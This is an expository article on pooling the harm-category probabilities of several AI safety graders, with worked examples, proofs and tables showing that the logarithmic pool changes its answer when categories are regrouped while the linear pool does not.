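# Combining several AI graders' judgments over coarse and fine harm categories: when pooling rules contradict themselves

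## Graders, category trees and the two common ways to average probabilities

Developers and outside researchers check AI systems for safety by collecting thousands of outputs and judging each one for harm. People cannot read them all, so other models, called graders, now do much of the judging. A grader reads an output, usually with the prompt that led to it, and judges whether the output is harmful and in what way. Evaluators often run several graders on the same output and combine their judgments with a fixed rule. Statisticians and philosophers have studied such rules since at least the 1960s as "opinion pooling", where the judgments came from human experts. Some common rules can produce two different combined answers from the same graders' numbers, depending on the order in which the evaluator carries out the steps.

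### What a grader returns

The simplest result a grader can give is a verdict. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, labels a text safe or unsafe. WildGuard, from Allen AI, gives a yes-or-no label for harmfulness and a separate label for whether the response is a refusal. ShieldGemma, from Google, gives a probability of violation for each of four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material). Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran all three on the answers that five open models gave to harmful questions. To get a common format, they counted a ShieldGemma result as "unsafe" if any of its four probabilities passed 0.5, so 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same.

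Other graders return a score on a scale, sometimes with a category. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) introduces SafeAtlas Guard, a grader that returns one of five ordered safety levels, a continuous risk score, and either one of 15 harm categories or "none".

A language model that answers with a label first computes a probability for every label it could give. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities from graders that rate the quality of texts on a scale such as 1 to 5. An evaluator can take the most probable label, the average score that the probabilities imply, or the full distribution. Two graders may both have 4 as their top label while one puts nearly all its probability on 4 and the other spreads it over 3, 4 and 5. In most of the paper's runs, the average score tracked human ratings better than the top label did, so the discarded probabilities evidently carried information.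 Probabilities over harm categories can be read from a grader in the same way. Classic pooling theory takes each grader's full distribution as input, which is a list of probabilities, one per category, that sum to 1.

### Why evaluators use more than one grader

Graders disagree more about some harms than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared how six widely used models from 2024 and 2025 graded the same responses. The models' judgments were fairly close on violence and similar subjects. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 diverged from the other five by marking most responses unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice. An evaluator using only Haiku would have reported a very different safety record from one using any of the other models.

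Averaging several graders dilutes quirks of this kind. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, adopted the average of three graders because it had the highest correlation with human ratings, 0.962. The gain was probably small, since the three graders' scores already correlated with one another above 0.961. Another reason to use several graders is to mix developers, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that graders favour outputs from their own model family in all four families it tested.

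Extra graders add less information than their number suggests, however, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent graders would. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

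### Harm categories as a tree

Most safety benchmarks sort harms into named categories, and many divide broad categories into narrower ones. One of the largest of these category trees is AIR 2024. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) built it by going line by line through eight government policies and 16 company policies, extracting every risk they mention, and grouping the risks from the bottom up into four levels.

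| Level 1 | Level 2 categories | Level 3 categories | Level 4 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| System & Operational Risks | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Content Safety Risks | 5 | 17 | 79 |
| Societal Risks | 5 | 14 | 52 |
| Legal & Rights-Related Risks | 4 | 8 | 145 |
| Total: 4 | 16 | 45 | 314 |

One path down the tree goes from System & Operational Risks to Operational Misuses, then to Advice in Heavily Regulated Industries, and finally to single fields such as legal or medical advice. Nearly half of the finest categories are under legal and rights-related risks, mostly because the compilers paired every kind of privacy violation with every kind of sensitive data (72 combinations) and every discriminatory activity with every protected characteristic (60 more). How finely a branch is divided therefore depends on how the source documents were worded and how the compilers chose to count, and is a poor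 guide to how much harm the branch contains.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned this tree into a test with 5,694 prompts spread over the 314 finest categories. GPT-4o grades the responses, using separate instructions for each category. It gives a response 0 if it helps with the risky request, 0.5 if it is ambiguous, and 1 if it refuses. The paper reports refusal rates at more than one level. At level 3, hate speech is the category that models refuse most consistently, but one level down, many models refuse far less often when the target is someone's gender, occupation or genetic information. Zeng and colleagues also use level 3 to compare models with the EU AI Act, whose concerns correspond to 23 categories at that level. The same evaluation therefore has some readers who want coarse figures and others who want fine ones, and they will expect the two sets to be consistent.

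*HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent tree with just two levels, which sorts harmful outputs into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. Violence & Extremism has three subcategories (incitement, graphic violence and animal cruelty). Fraud & Deception has six, including phishing, financial scams and document forgery.

### Partitions, and an example with two graders

To do arithmetic with such categories, an evaluator needs a partition, which is a set of categories of which exactly one applies to each output. A harm taxonomy is not a partition because it has no category for harmless outputs. Adding a "safe" category fixes this and turns HarmProfile's two levels into a coarse partition of 16 categories and a fine one of 58, provided that no output belongs to two categories at the same level (real categories often do overlap). The two partitions divide the same outputs into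 different numbers of categories.

A small case is enough to work with. Suppose an output drafts a message that demands money from a stranger and hints at what will happen if he does not pay. The evaluator files each output under its main harm, with three fine categories: safe, violence and fraud. Two graders return these probabilities:

| | Safe | Violence | Fraud | Harm (violence + fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
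| Grader 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Grader 2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Because violence and fraud exclude each other, the probability of harm at the coarse level is the sum of their probabilities at the fine level. A grader is coherent if its probabilities satisfy this rule at every level. Both graders assign 0.40 to safe and 0.60 to harm. They differ only in the within-group split, which is how each grader divides the broad category's probability among the narrower ones. Grader 1 assigns eleven twelfths of its harm probability to violence, and grader 2 assigns the same share to fraud.

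The numbers are invented, but the pattern is not far-fetched. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of all responses as unsafe, which looks like rough agreement. The rates within single subcategories were much further apart:

| Share of responses flagged unsafe | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subcategories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
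| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |

ShieldGemma's rate on fraud is near zero, probably because none of its four policies mentions fraud. These are rates over many responses, not probabilities for a single response, so the parallel is inexact. Still, they show that graders can have similar overall rates but differ widely on individual categories.

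### The linear pool and the logarithmic pool

A pooling rule takes the graders' distributions and returns one distribution over the same categories. Both standard rules give each grader a weight, and the weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are zero or more and sum to 1. Equal weights are the obvious default, but an evaluator may have reason to trust some graders more. In recent work on combining language models' predictions, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) learns the weights from past forecasts, and *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) uses wagers placed by the models as weights. If one grader has weight 1 and the rest have 0, either rule returns that grader's distribution.

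The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average. Write $p_i(c)$ for the probability that grader $i$ gives to category $c$. Then the pooled probability is

$$p(c) = w_1 p_1(c) + w_2 p_2(c) + \dots + w_n p_n(c).$$

*Opinion Pooling*, a survey by Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), traces this rule back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. If each grader's probabilities sum to 1, the averages do too, so the results need no further adjustment.

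The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, multiplies where the linear pool adds. It takes the weighted geometric average of the graders' probabilities for each category and then divides by the total over all categories $d$ of the partition:

$$p(c) = \frac{p_1(c)^{w_1} \times p_2(c)^{w_2} \times \dots \times p_n(c)^{w_n}}{\sum_d p_1(d)^{w_1} \times p_2(d)^{w_2} \times \dots \times p_n(d)^{w_n}}.$$

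The rule gets its name because a geometric average is an ordinary average of logarithms. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) credits it to Peter Hammond, citing a 1986 review by Genest and Zidek. The division is necessary because geometric averages of probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever graders with nonzero weight differ. It also makes the pooled probability of one category depend on the probabilities the graders gave to all the others.

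Two graders with equal weights assign probabilities to two outcomes, safe and harm. One gives harm a probability of 0.90 and the other gives it 0.50. The linear pool averages these to get (0.90 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.70. The logarithmic pool uses geometric averages, which are √(0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.671 for harm and √(0.10 × 0.50) ≈ 0.224 for safe. It then divides each by their sum, 0.894, so the pooled probability of harm is 0.671 / 0.894 = 0.75.

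When there are only two outcomes, taking the geometric average of the graders' odds gives the same number more quickly. The odds of harm against safe are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, the geometric average of 9 and 1 is 3, and odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 0.75. The logarithmic pool lands closer to the confident grader because it works with ratios, so a grader that gives safe only 0.10, a fifth of the other grader's figure, has a large effect on the result.

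Under the logarithmic pool, any grader with nonzero weight can veto a category by giving it probability 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the other graders returned. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this as a feature, because it lets any member of a group rule an outcome out. For a safety evaluator it can be a serious fault, since one grader that fails to recognize fraud could remove it from the combined result. The rule can also become undefined. If every category has a zero from some grader, all the products are 0 and can't be rescaled to sum to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore define the rule only for distributions without zeros. Liu and colleagues, who use a form of the logarithmic pool, add a tiny constant to every probability before taking logarithms. They also divide the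 weighted sum of logarithms by 0.7, so the exponents add up to about 1.43 and the pooled distribution is sharper than under the standard formula.

### Two questions about order

An evaluator with the two graders' numbers for safe, violence and fraud may need just one figure, the combined probability of harm. There are two ways to get it. She can add violence and fraud for each grader first, and then pool the two-outcome distributions. Or she can pool the three-outcome distributions and add violence and fraud afterwards. Does the order of grouping and pooling change the answer? A rule has marginalization consistency if the two routes agree for every possible set of graders' distributions and every way of grouping the categories. ("Marginalizing" is the statistician's word for adding up fine probabilities to get coarse ones.)

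The other question concerns new evidence. Suppose the evaluator learns that the account behind the request has been sending payment links to strangers, and judges this three times as likely if the output is fraud as if it is violent or safe. She updates with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities, by multiplying each category's probability by the relative likelihood of the evidence in that category and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For grader 1, the products are 0.40 for safe, 0.55 for violence and 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 for fraud. Dividing by their sum, 1.10, gives updated probabilities of about 0.36, 0.50 and 0.14.

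She can update both graders in this way and then pool them, or pool the original numbers and update the result once. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same answer. Madansky proposed this property, called external Bayesianity, in 1964. Dietrich and List say it matters in practice because, without it, whoever controls when a piece of evidence comes out can steer the combined judgment by choosing the timing.

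## Averaging probabilities: why the linear pool survives regrouping

An evaluator who uses the linear pool gets the same probability of harm whether she groups the categories before or after pooling. In the running example, grader 1 gives violence 0.55 and fraud 0.05, and grader 2 gives the reverse. If she pools first, with equal weights, she gets 0.30 for violence and 0.30 for fraud, which add up to 0.60. If she groups first, each grader's probability of harm is 0.60, and so is their average.

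### The definition and a two-line proof

Let $C$ be a broad category made up of fine categories $c$. Write $p_i$ for grader $i$'s distribution over the fine categories and $\bar p_i$ for its distribution over the broad ones, so that $\bar p_i(C)$ is the sum of $p_i(c)$ over all $c$ in $C$. A pooling rule $F$ has marginalization consistency if

$$F(\bar p_1, \dots, \bar p_n)(C) = \sum_{c \in C} F(p_1, \dots, p_n)(c)$$

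for every set of graders' distributions, every way of grouping the categories and every broad category $C$. On the left the evaluator groups and then pools. On the right she pools and then groups.

The linear pool passes because she can add up a table of numbers by rows or by columns and get the same total:

$$\begin{aligned} \sum_{c \in C} \big( w_1 p_1(c) + \dots + w_n p_n(c) \big) &= w_1 \sum_{c \in C} p_1(c) + \dots + w_n \sum_{c \in C} p_n(c) \\ &= w_1 \bar p_1(C) + \dots + w_n \bar p_n(C). \end{aligned}$$

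This saves work in statistics, where models often contain "nuisance parameters", quantities that the model needs but that nobody wants to know for their own sake. *Combining Evidence* (2022) notes that under linear pooling a statistician can average these out before or after combining several models, with the same result. A safety evaluator benefits similarly. If one grader returns 58 probabilities and another returns only a probability of harm, she can still pool them at the coarse level and get the same result there as if she had the second grader's finer probabilities.

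### McConway's theorem

Hardly any other rule has this property. In 1981 the statistician K. J. McConway proved that, with three or more categories, any rule that has marginalization consistency and preserves zeros must be a linear pool. A rule preserves zeros if a category that every grader gives probability 0 also has a pooled probability of 0. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, sets out McConway's results as a chain that is short enough to sketch here.

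One permissible grouping sorts outputs into just two categories, "violence" and "anything else". Grader $i$'s opinion then reduces to $p_i(\text{violence})$, because the other probability is 1 minus that. Consistency requires the pooled probability of violence to be the same before and after the grouping, so it can depend only on the graders' probabilities for violence, not on how they divided the rest between fraud and safe. Some function $G_{\text{violence}}$ must therefore turn the list of graders' probabilities for violence into the pooled one, and the same argument gives a function for every other event. Philosophers call this property eventwise independence.

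So far each event could have its own function. Zero preservation rules this out. Suppose the graders give violence the probabilities $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, give fraud 0, and leave the remainder, $1 - x$, for safe. The pooled probabilities must sum to 1 and fraud contributes nothing, so

$$G_{\text{violence}}(x) = 1 - G_{\text{safe}}(1 - x).$$

The same reasoning with violence and fraud swapped gives $G_{\text{fraud}}(x) = 1 - G_{\text{safe}}(1 - x)$, so the functions for violence and fraud are identical. Repeating this with other categories shows that they all share a single function $G$. Groups such as harm share it too, because when every grader gives one member of a group probability 0, the group has the same probability as the other member.

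If the graders give violence the probabilities $x$ and fraud the probabilities $y$, they give harm $x + y$. The pooled probability of harm must equal the sum of the pooled probabilities of its parts, so $G(x + y) = G(x) + G(y)$. Multiplying every grader's probability by a fraction therefore multiplies the pooled probability by the same fraction. Since $G$ is never negative, additivity also means that it never decreases when the graders' probabilities rise, so the same scaling holds for factors that are not fractions. $G$ must then have the form $G(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n$. The weight $w_i$ is the pooled probability of a category when grader $i$ is certain of it and all the others give it 0, so it cannot be negative. When all the graders are certain of a category, its pooled probability must be 1, so the weights sum to 1.

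The condition of three categories matters because with only two, as Lehrer and Wagner (1983) point out in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, a wide variety of nonlinear rules meet the same requirements. The median is one example. If an evaluator takes the median of the graders' probabilities for harm and the median for safe, the two always sum to 1. With three categories, the medians may not sum to 1. Suppose each of three graders gives 0.8 to a different category and 0.1 to each of the other two. The median for every category is then 0.1, and the total is 0.3.

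An evaluator who does not need every grouping also has some freedom to use nonlinear rules. On a severity scale, she may want only the probabilities that an output reaches at least level 2, at least level 3, and so on. Each of these events contains the next. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, show that nonlinear rules can handle such nested events, for example by squaring the graders' average. Averages of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.64, 0.25 and 0.01, which are consistent because they still fall as the level rises. But the probability of exactly level 2 is now 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, while the graders' own average was 0.30. Squaring that 0.30 directly would give 0.09.

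### What happens without zero preservation

Zero preservation sounds harmless, but an evaluator might have reason to drop it. If none of her graders can recognize document forgery, she may not want their zeros to settle the matter. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, worked out what consistency alone allows. The rule must have the form

$$p(c) = w_1 p_1(c) + \dots + w_n p_n(c) + (1 - w_1 - \dots - w_n)\, q(c),$$

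where $q$ is a fixed distribution that does not depend on the graders. It is still an average, with $q$ as a sort of extra grader that returns the same probabilities for every output.

The evaluator could use the base rates of the categories as $q$. Suppose these are 0.90 for safe and 0.05 each for violence and fraud, and she gives each grader a weight of 0.4 and $q$ the remaining 0.2. In the running example, the pooled probability of violence is 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. Fraud also gets 0.25, so harm is 0.50. Grouping first also gives 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.50. However, the pool no longer preserves agreement, because both graders put harm at 0.60 and the combined figure is 0.50.

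Genest's weights can be negative, in which case a grader's confidence in a category lowers its pooled probability. Each weight, and the sum of any subset of the weights, must lie between −1 and 1. With many categories, any negative weights must also be very small. A negatively weighted grader may put all its probability on any one category, so $q$ must be large enough in every category to keep the pooled probability from falling below zero. With $k$ categories, the negative weights can therefore total at most $1/(k-1)$ in absolute value, which is less than 0.02 for the 58 categories of HarmProfile's finer level. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), which studies the same formula for continuous quantities, keeps all the weights at zero or above.

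### One weight per grader, for every category

In both McConway's theorem and Genest's formula, a grader has the same weight for every category. Evaluators have good reasons to want weights that vary by category. For example, ShieldGemma flagged almost no fraud, so it seems natural to ignore its judgments on fraud but still count its judgments on assault. Dietrich and List grant that people would ideally get more weight on events within their expertise, but warn that the results may then not be probabilities.

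The running example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the evaluator regards grader 1 as the expert on violence and grader 2 as the expert on fraud, and sets the weights accordingly:

| | Weights (grader 1 / grader 2) | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Weighted average | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.286 |
| Violence | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.357 |
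| Fraud | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.357 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.000 |

The weighted averages sum to 1.40, not 1. The total depends on the graders' probabilities, and no weights that vary by category make it 1 for all inputs. For example, if grader 1 moves 0.10 of its probability from violence to fraud, the total changes by 0.10 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −0.08. The total stays fixed under every such move only if grader 1 has the same weight in every category.

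Dividing everything by 1.40, as in the last column, makes the figures sum to 1 but gives a probability of harm of 0.714, although both graders put it at 0.60. If the evaluator had grouped the categories first, she would have got 0.60 whatever weights she used for harm. The rescaled figure also depends heavily on how each grader splits the 0.60 between violence and fraud. If the two graders swap opinions, so that the violence expert gives 0.05 to violence and the fraud expert gives 0.05 to fraud, the averages are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. The rescaled probability of harm is then 0.333, although each grader still puts it at 0.60.

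The direction of this change makes some sense, because an alarm from an expert in its own field deserves more attention than one from a grader outside its field. The sizes are harder to defend, since they come from dividing by 1.40 or 0.60 and not from any estimate of how often each grader is wrong.

A safer way to use expertise is to let the weights vary between outputs but use the same weights for every category within an output. In AIR-Bench every prompt belongs to a known category, so an evaluator could give the graders weights of 0.1 and 0.9 for all their probabilities on a fraud prompt. If the running example came from a fraud prompt, the pooled probabilities would be 0.40 for safe, 0.10 for violence and 0.50 for fraud, and the probability of harm would be 0.60 whether she pooled before or after combining violence and fraud. But a fraud prompt may draw a violent reply, in which case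 she has given the wrong grader most of the weight.

### Is the property worth having?

The case for consistency is partly practical. Eventwise independence, which McConway showed is equivalent to marginalization consistency, lets a panel deal with one question at a time. Dietrich and List add that it prevents whoever sets the list of questions from manipulating the answer to one by adding or removing others. The choice of categories in a harm taxonomy can have the same effect unintentionally. AIR 2024, for example, could reasonably have divided privacy violations into more or fewer categories. Under the linear pool, such choices cannot change the combined probability of harm as long as each grader's own probability of harm stays the same.

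Elkin and Pettigrew give a more philosophical reason, which is that a group's probability that a coin will land heads should not depend on what its members think about this year's global temperature. That is persuasive for unrelated questions, but less so for the parts of a single question. Dietrich and List ask why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on what people think of the combination and not on what they think of snow and wind separately. The theorem relies on such odd combinations. Its proof starts by using "anything except violence", which groups fraud with harmless outputs, and no evaluator would report that as a category.

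Kyburg and Pittarelli (1992), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, go further and count the property as a defect. They imagine a Mr. X who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors, and to test their judgment he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The first gives New Jersey 0.85 and is certain that Nixon is human, while the second gives it 0.90 and is certain that he is not. Given all their answers, Mr. X should ignore the second professor and answer 0.85. If he had seen only the answers about residence, he would sensibly have weighted the two equally and answered 0.875. Grouping first would have lost the information that discredited the second professor.

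This example bears on the choice of weights. Kyburg and Pittarelli define the property for "a fixed set of pooling weights", and the linear pool allows Mr. X to read the full answers before he fixes his. Once he has chosen 1 and 0, he gets 0.85 whether he pools before or after regrouping. An evaluator can likewise study her graders' fine-level mistakes on a test set, choose weights, and then use them at every level. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who saw only coarse data would have chosen other weights. But it is reasonable for those two evaluators to disagree, because one knows more than the other.

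Kyburg and Pittarelli also object that averaging can make events dependent when every expert considers them independent. Suppose one expert thinks a coin lands heads with probability 0.1 and another thinks 0.5, and both regard successive tosses as independent. Their probabilities for two heads in a row are 0.01 and 0.25, which average to 0.13. But the pooled probability of heads on a single toss is 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. Kyburg and Pittarelli construct a pair of bets, fair by the pooled numbers, on which the group loses money on average if the coin's true chance of heads is between 0.1 and 0.5, and breaks even on average if it is exactly 0.1 or 0.5. The linear pool therefore suits cases where one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, and it does worse when the truth lies between them. This problem is not particular to the linear pool, since Dietrich and List report that the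 logarithmic pool also fails to preserve independence unless one person has all the weight. Lehrer and Wagner doubt that losing independence matters much when the experts are judging a list of exclusive possibilities, such as which horse will win a race, because independence between "a or b wins" and "b or c wins" would usually be an accident of the numbers.

The most serious objection comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley. Kyburg and Pittarelli credit him with observing that fine-level distributions contain more information than coarse ones, because one can work out the coarse figures from the fine ones but usually not the reverse. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Lindley and, separately, Genest and Zidek also argued that a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief and so need not behave like one. For an evaluator who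 treats the graders' outputs as evidence, the two routes need not agree, because pooling at the fine level takes more evidence into account.

In the running example, the extra evidence is that the graders agree on harm for incompatible reasons. One evaluator might conclude that both are guessing and lower her probability of harm below 0.60. Another might raise it because she thinks a message that one grader reads as a threat and the other as a scam is very probably harmful. Which evaluator is right depends on how these graders make mistakes, and labelled outputs could settle it. An evaluator who has such data should use it, and Lindley's objection is then correct. Without it, she has no grounds for moving the figure either way, and 0.60 is a sensible default. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, offer some support for this default from within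 Lindley's approach. They considered a decision maker who applies Bayes' theorem to the experts' probabilities but has specified only their expected values. Given a further consistency condition, her answer is a linear pool with her own prior probability as an extra term. The linear pool has other faults, such as failing the test of updating on shared evidence, but anyone who prefers a fixed formula that reacts to the within-group splits needs a reason for it to move the probability of harm in one direction rather than the other.

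## Averaging logarithms: how splitting a category changes the answer

Under the logarithmic pool, the evaluator gets two different probabilities of harm from the same two graders. If she groups violence and fraud first, each grader puts harm at 0.60. The geometric average of 0.60 and 0.60 is 0.60, and safe likewise stays at 0.40. If she pools the three fine categories with equal weights and adds up afterwards, she gets 0.453:

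| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Geometric average | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.547 |
| Violence | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.227 |
| Fraud | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.166 | 0.227 |
| Violence + fraud | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.332 | 0.453 |

An evaluator who flags every output with a probability of harm above one half would flag this one if she grouped the categories before pooling, but pass it if she pooled first. A geometric average is well below the ordinary average when the numbers are far apart, so violence and fraud drop to 0.166 each, compared with 0.30 under the linear pool. The graders agree about safe, so averaging leaves its probability unchanged, and rescaling then adds to it most of the probability that harm lost.

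### Deriving the gap

Write $H$ for harm and $s_i(c)$ for the share of grader $i$'s harm probability that goes to category $c$, so that $p_i(c) = \bar p_i(H)\, s_i(c)$. Grader 1's shares are 11/12 for violence and 1/12 for fraud, and grader 2's are the reverse. Each product in the logarithmic pool's formula therefore breaks into a part that depends only on the coarse probabilities and a part that depends only on the shares. Adding up over the categories in harm gives

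$$\sum_{c \in H} \prod_i p_i(c)^{w_i} = \prod_i \bar p_i(H)^{w_i} \times \sum_{c \in H} \prod_i s_i(c)^{w_i},$$

where $\prod_i$ stands for multiplication over all the graders. The last sum is the affinity of the graders' splits, $A_H$. (For two graders with equal weights, statisticians call it the Bhattacharyya coefficient.)

To get the pooled odds of harm against safe, divide this total by the corresponding product for safe. Rescaling doesn't affect the odds, since it divides both by the same number. Without the affinity, the result would be the odds from pooling at the coarse level. So

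$$\text{fine-level odds of harm} = \text{coarse-level odds of harm} \times A_H.$$

In the running example, violence and fraud each contribute √(11/12 × 1/12) ≈ 0.276 to the affinity, for a total of 0.553. Multiplying the coarse-level odds of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 by this affinity gives odds of 0.829, or a probability of 0.829 / 1.829 = 0.453.

The affinity multiplies the odds, so only borderline outputs change verdict. With an affinity of 0.553, a coarse-level probability of 0.99 falls to 0.982, and only outputs with a coarse-level probability between 0.50 and 0.644 drop below one half. Unequal weights shrink the effect. With weights of 0.9 for grader 1 and 0.1 for grader 2, the affinity is 0.827 and the fine-level probability of harm is 0.554.

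### Why splitting harm can only favour safe

The affinity never exceeds 1. This follows from Hölder's inequality, which holds for any non-negative numbers $a_i(c)$ and any weights that sum to 1:

$$\sum_c \prod_i a_i(c)^{w_i} \le \prod_i \Big( \sum_c a_i(c) \Big)^{w_i}.$$

If we substitute the shares $s_i(c)$ for $a_i(c)$, the left-hand side is the affinity and the right-hand side is 1, because each grader's shares sum to 1. *Combining probability distributions* (De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) applies the same inequality to whole distributions to prove that the product of several experts' densities always has a finite total and can be rescaled.

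A shorter argument also shows when the affinity equals 1. A weighted geometric average is never larger than the weighted arithmetic average of the same numbers, so

$$A_H = \sum_{c \in H} \prod_i s_i(c)^{w_i} \le \sum_{c \in H} \sum_i w_i s_i(c) = \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The two averages are equal only if all the numbers being averaged are equal. The affinity is therefore 1 only if every grader with nonzero weight divides harm among the subcategories in the same way. It is 0 if every subcategory gets a zero share from at least one such grader.

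So if the evaluator splits harm and leaves safe whole, and the graders' coarse probabilities stay fixed, the pooled probability of safe rises or stays the same. Further splits have the same effect. If she divides violence into threats and gore, the violence term in the sum is multiplied by its own affinity, which also can't exceed 1. Harm taxonomies tend to have dozens of harmful categories, so an evaluator who adds a single safe category to one of them builds in a tilt toward safe before any grading happens.

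Elkin and Pettigrew give a weather example of the same effect. Rodrigo and Stefan both think there is a 1/2 chance of no rain. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and Stefan gives the reverse. The affinity of their splits is 0.943, so the pooled odds of rain fall from 1 to 0.943 and the probability of no rain rises from 0.50 to about 0.515. The shift is small because they disagree only mildly about the kind of rain. But it moves the pooled probability away from the 1/2 they both gave, so the pooling rule fails what Elkin and Pettigrew call local unanimity preservation. The rule passes their weaker, global version, which applies when people agree about every category.

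A pooled probability can reasonably fall outside the range of the individual opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident about a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Her confidence should arguably rise above 97%, because the colleague's view is further support. This reasoning doesn't justify the logarithmic pool's result in the running example, where both graders give harm a probability of 0.6 and the pool lowers it to 0.453. If the evaluator sold a bet paying 1 in case of harm at a price of 0.453, she would lose an average of 0.147 per bet according to both graders.

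The result also conflicts with a property people often cite in favour of the logarithmic pool. De Carvalho and colleagues call it relative propensity consistency, and explain informally that if all the experts consider one event more probable than another, the pool should rank them the same way. The pool does this for single categories of the partition but may not for a merged category. Here, both graders give harm a higher probability than safe, but the fine-level pool ranks safe above harm.

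Geometric averages are not the only ones with this problem. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* describes a family of rules, called Hölder pools, that raise each probability to a power $\alpha$, average the results, take the root and rescale. The linear pool is the case $\alpha = 1$, and the logarithmic pool is the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 0. In the running example, with equal weights, every member of the family gives 0.60 at the coarse level. At the fine level they differ:

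| Power $\alpha$ | Rule | Probability of harm, pooled at the fine level |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Harmonic average | 0.314 |
| 0 (limit) | Logarithmic pool | 0.453 |
| 0.5 | | 0.538 |
| 1 | Linear pool | 0.600 |
| 2 | | 0.661 |

When an evaluator pools the graders' probabilities with a power mean, splitting the harm category lowers the pooled probability of harm if the exponent is below 1 and raises it if the exponent is above 1. Choosing an exponent between 0 (the logarithmic pool) and 1 (the linear pool) reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

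### When safe has parts too

She could also split safe, for instance into refusals and harmless answers. The same derivation then gives safe an affinity $A_S$ of its own, and

$$\text{fine-level odds of harm} = \text{coarse-level odds of harm} \times \frac{A_H}{A_S}.$$

Suppose grader 1 divides its 0.40 for safe into 0.36 for refusal and 0.04 for a harmless answer, and grader 2 does the reverse. The affinity within safe is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6. Four partitions of the same outputs now give four probabilities of harm:

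| | Safe whole | Safe split |
|---|---|---|
| Harm whole | 0.600 | 0.714 |
| Harm split | 0.453 | 0.580 |

Splitting both sides brings the answer back near 0.60 only because the two affinities happen to be close. An evaluator can't assume they will be close, since graders may agree perfectly about what a refusal is and still disagree about kinds of harm.

With any number of broad categories, the fine-level probability of category $C$ is its coarse-level probability times its affinity, rescaled over all the broad categories $D$:

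$$p_{\text{fine}}(C) = \frac{A_C\; p_{\text{coarse}}(C)}{\sum_D A_D\; p_{\text{coarse}}(D)}.$$

The two routes agree if all the affinities are equal, even if none of them is 1. Otherwise, broad categories where the graders disagree about the split among subcategories lose probability to those where they agree. This can change which kind of harm gets the highest probability and whether the output counts as harmful.

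The logarithmic pool is more consistent when a category is removed than when two are merged. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that if everyone rules out some outcomes and rescales, the pool keeps the same ratios among those that remain. If the evaluator learns for certain that the output is not fraud, violence gets 0.293 whether she removes fraud from each grader's distribution before pooling or from the pooled distribution afterwards. This stability under new information is a large part of why people keep using the logarithmic pool.

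### More subcategories and near-zero scores

A finer taxonomy gives graders more room to disagree. Suppose each of two graders puts harm at 0.60 and gives 90% of that to one subcategory, but they pick different ones. Each spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining subcategories. The pooled probability of harm then depends heavily on how many subcategories there are:

| Subcategories of harm | Affinity | Probability of harm, pooled at the fine level |
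|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.474 |
| 3 | 0.474 | 0.416 |
| 6 | 0.348 | 0.343 |
| 57 | 0.178 | 0.211 |

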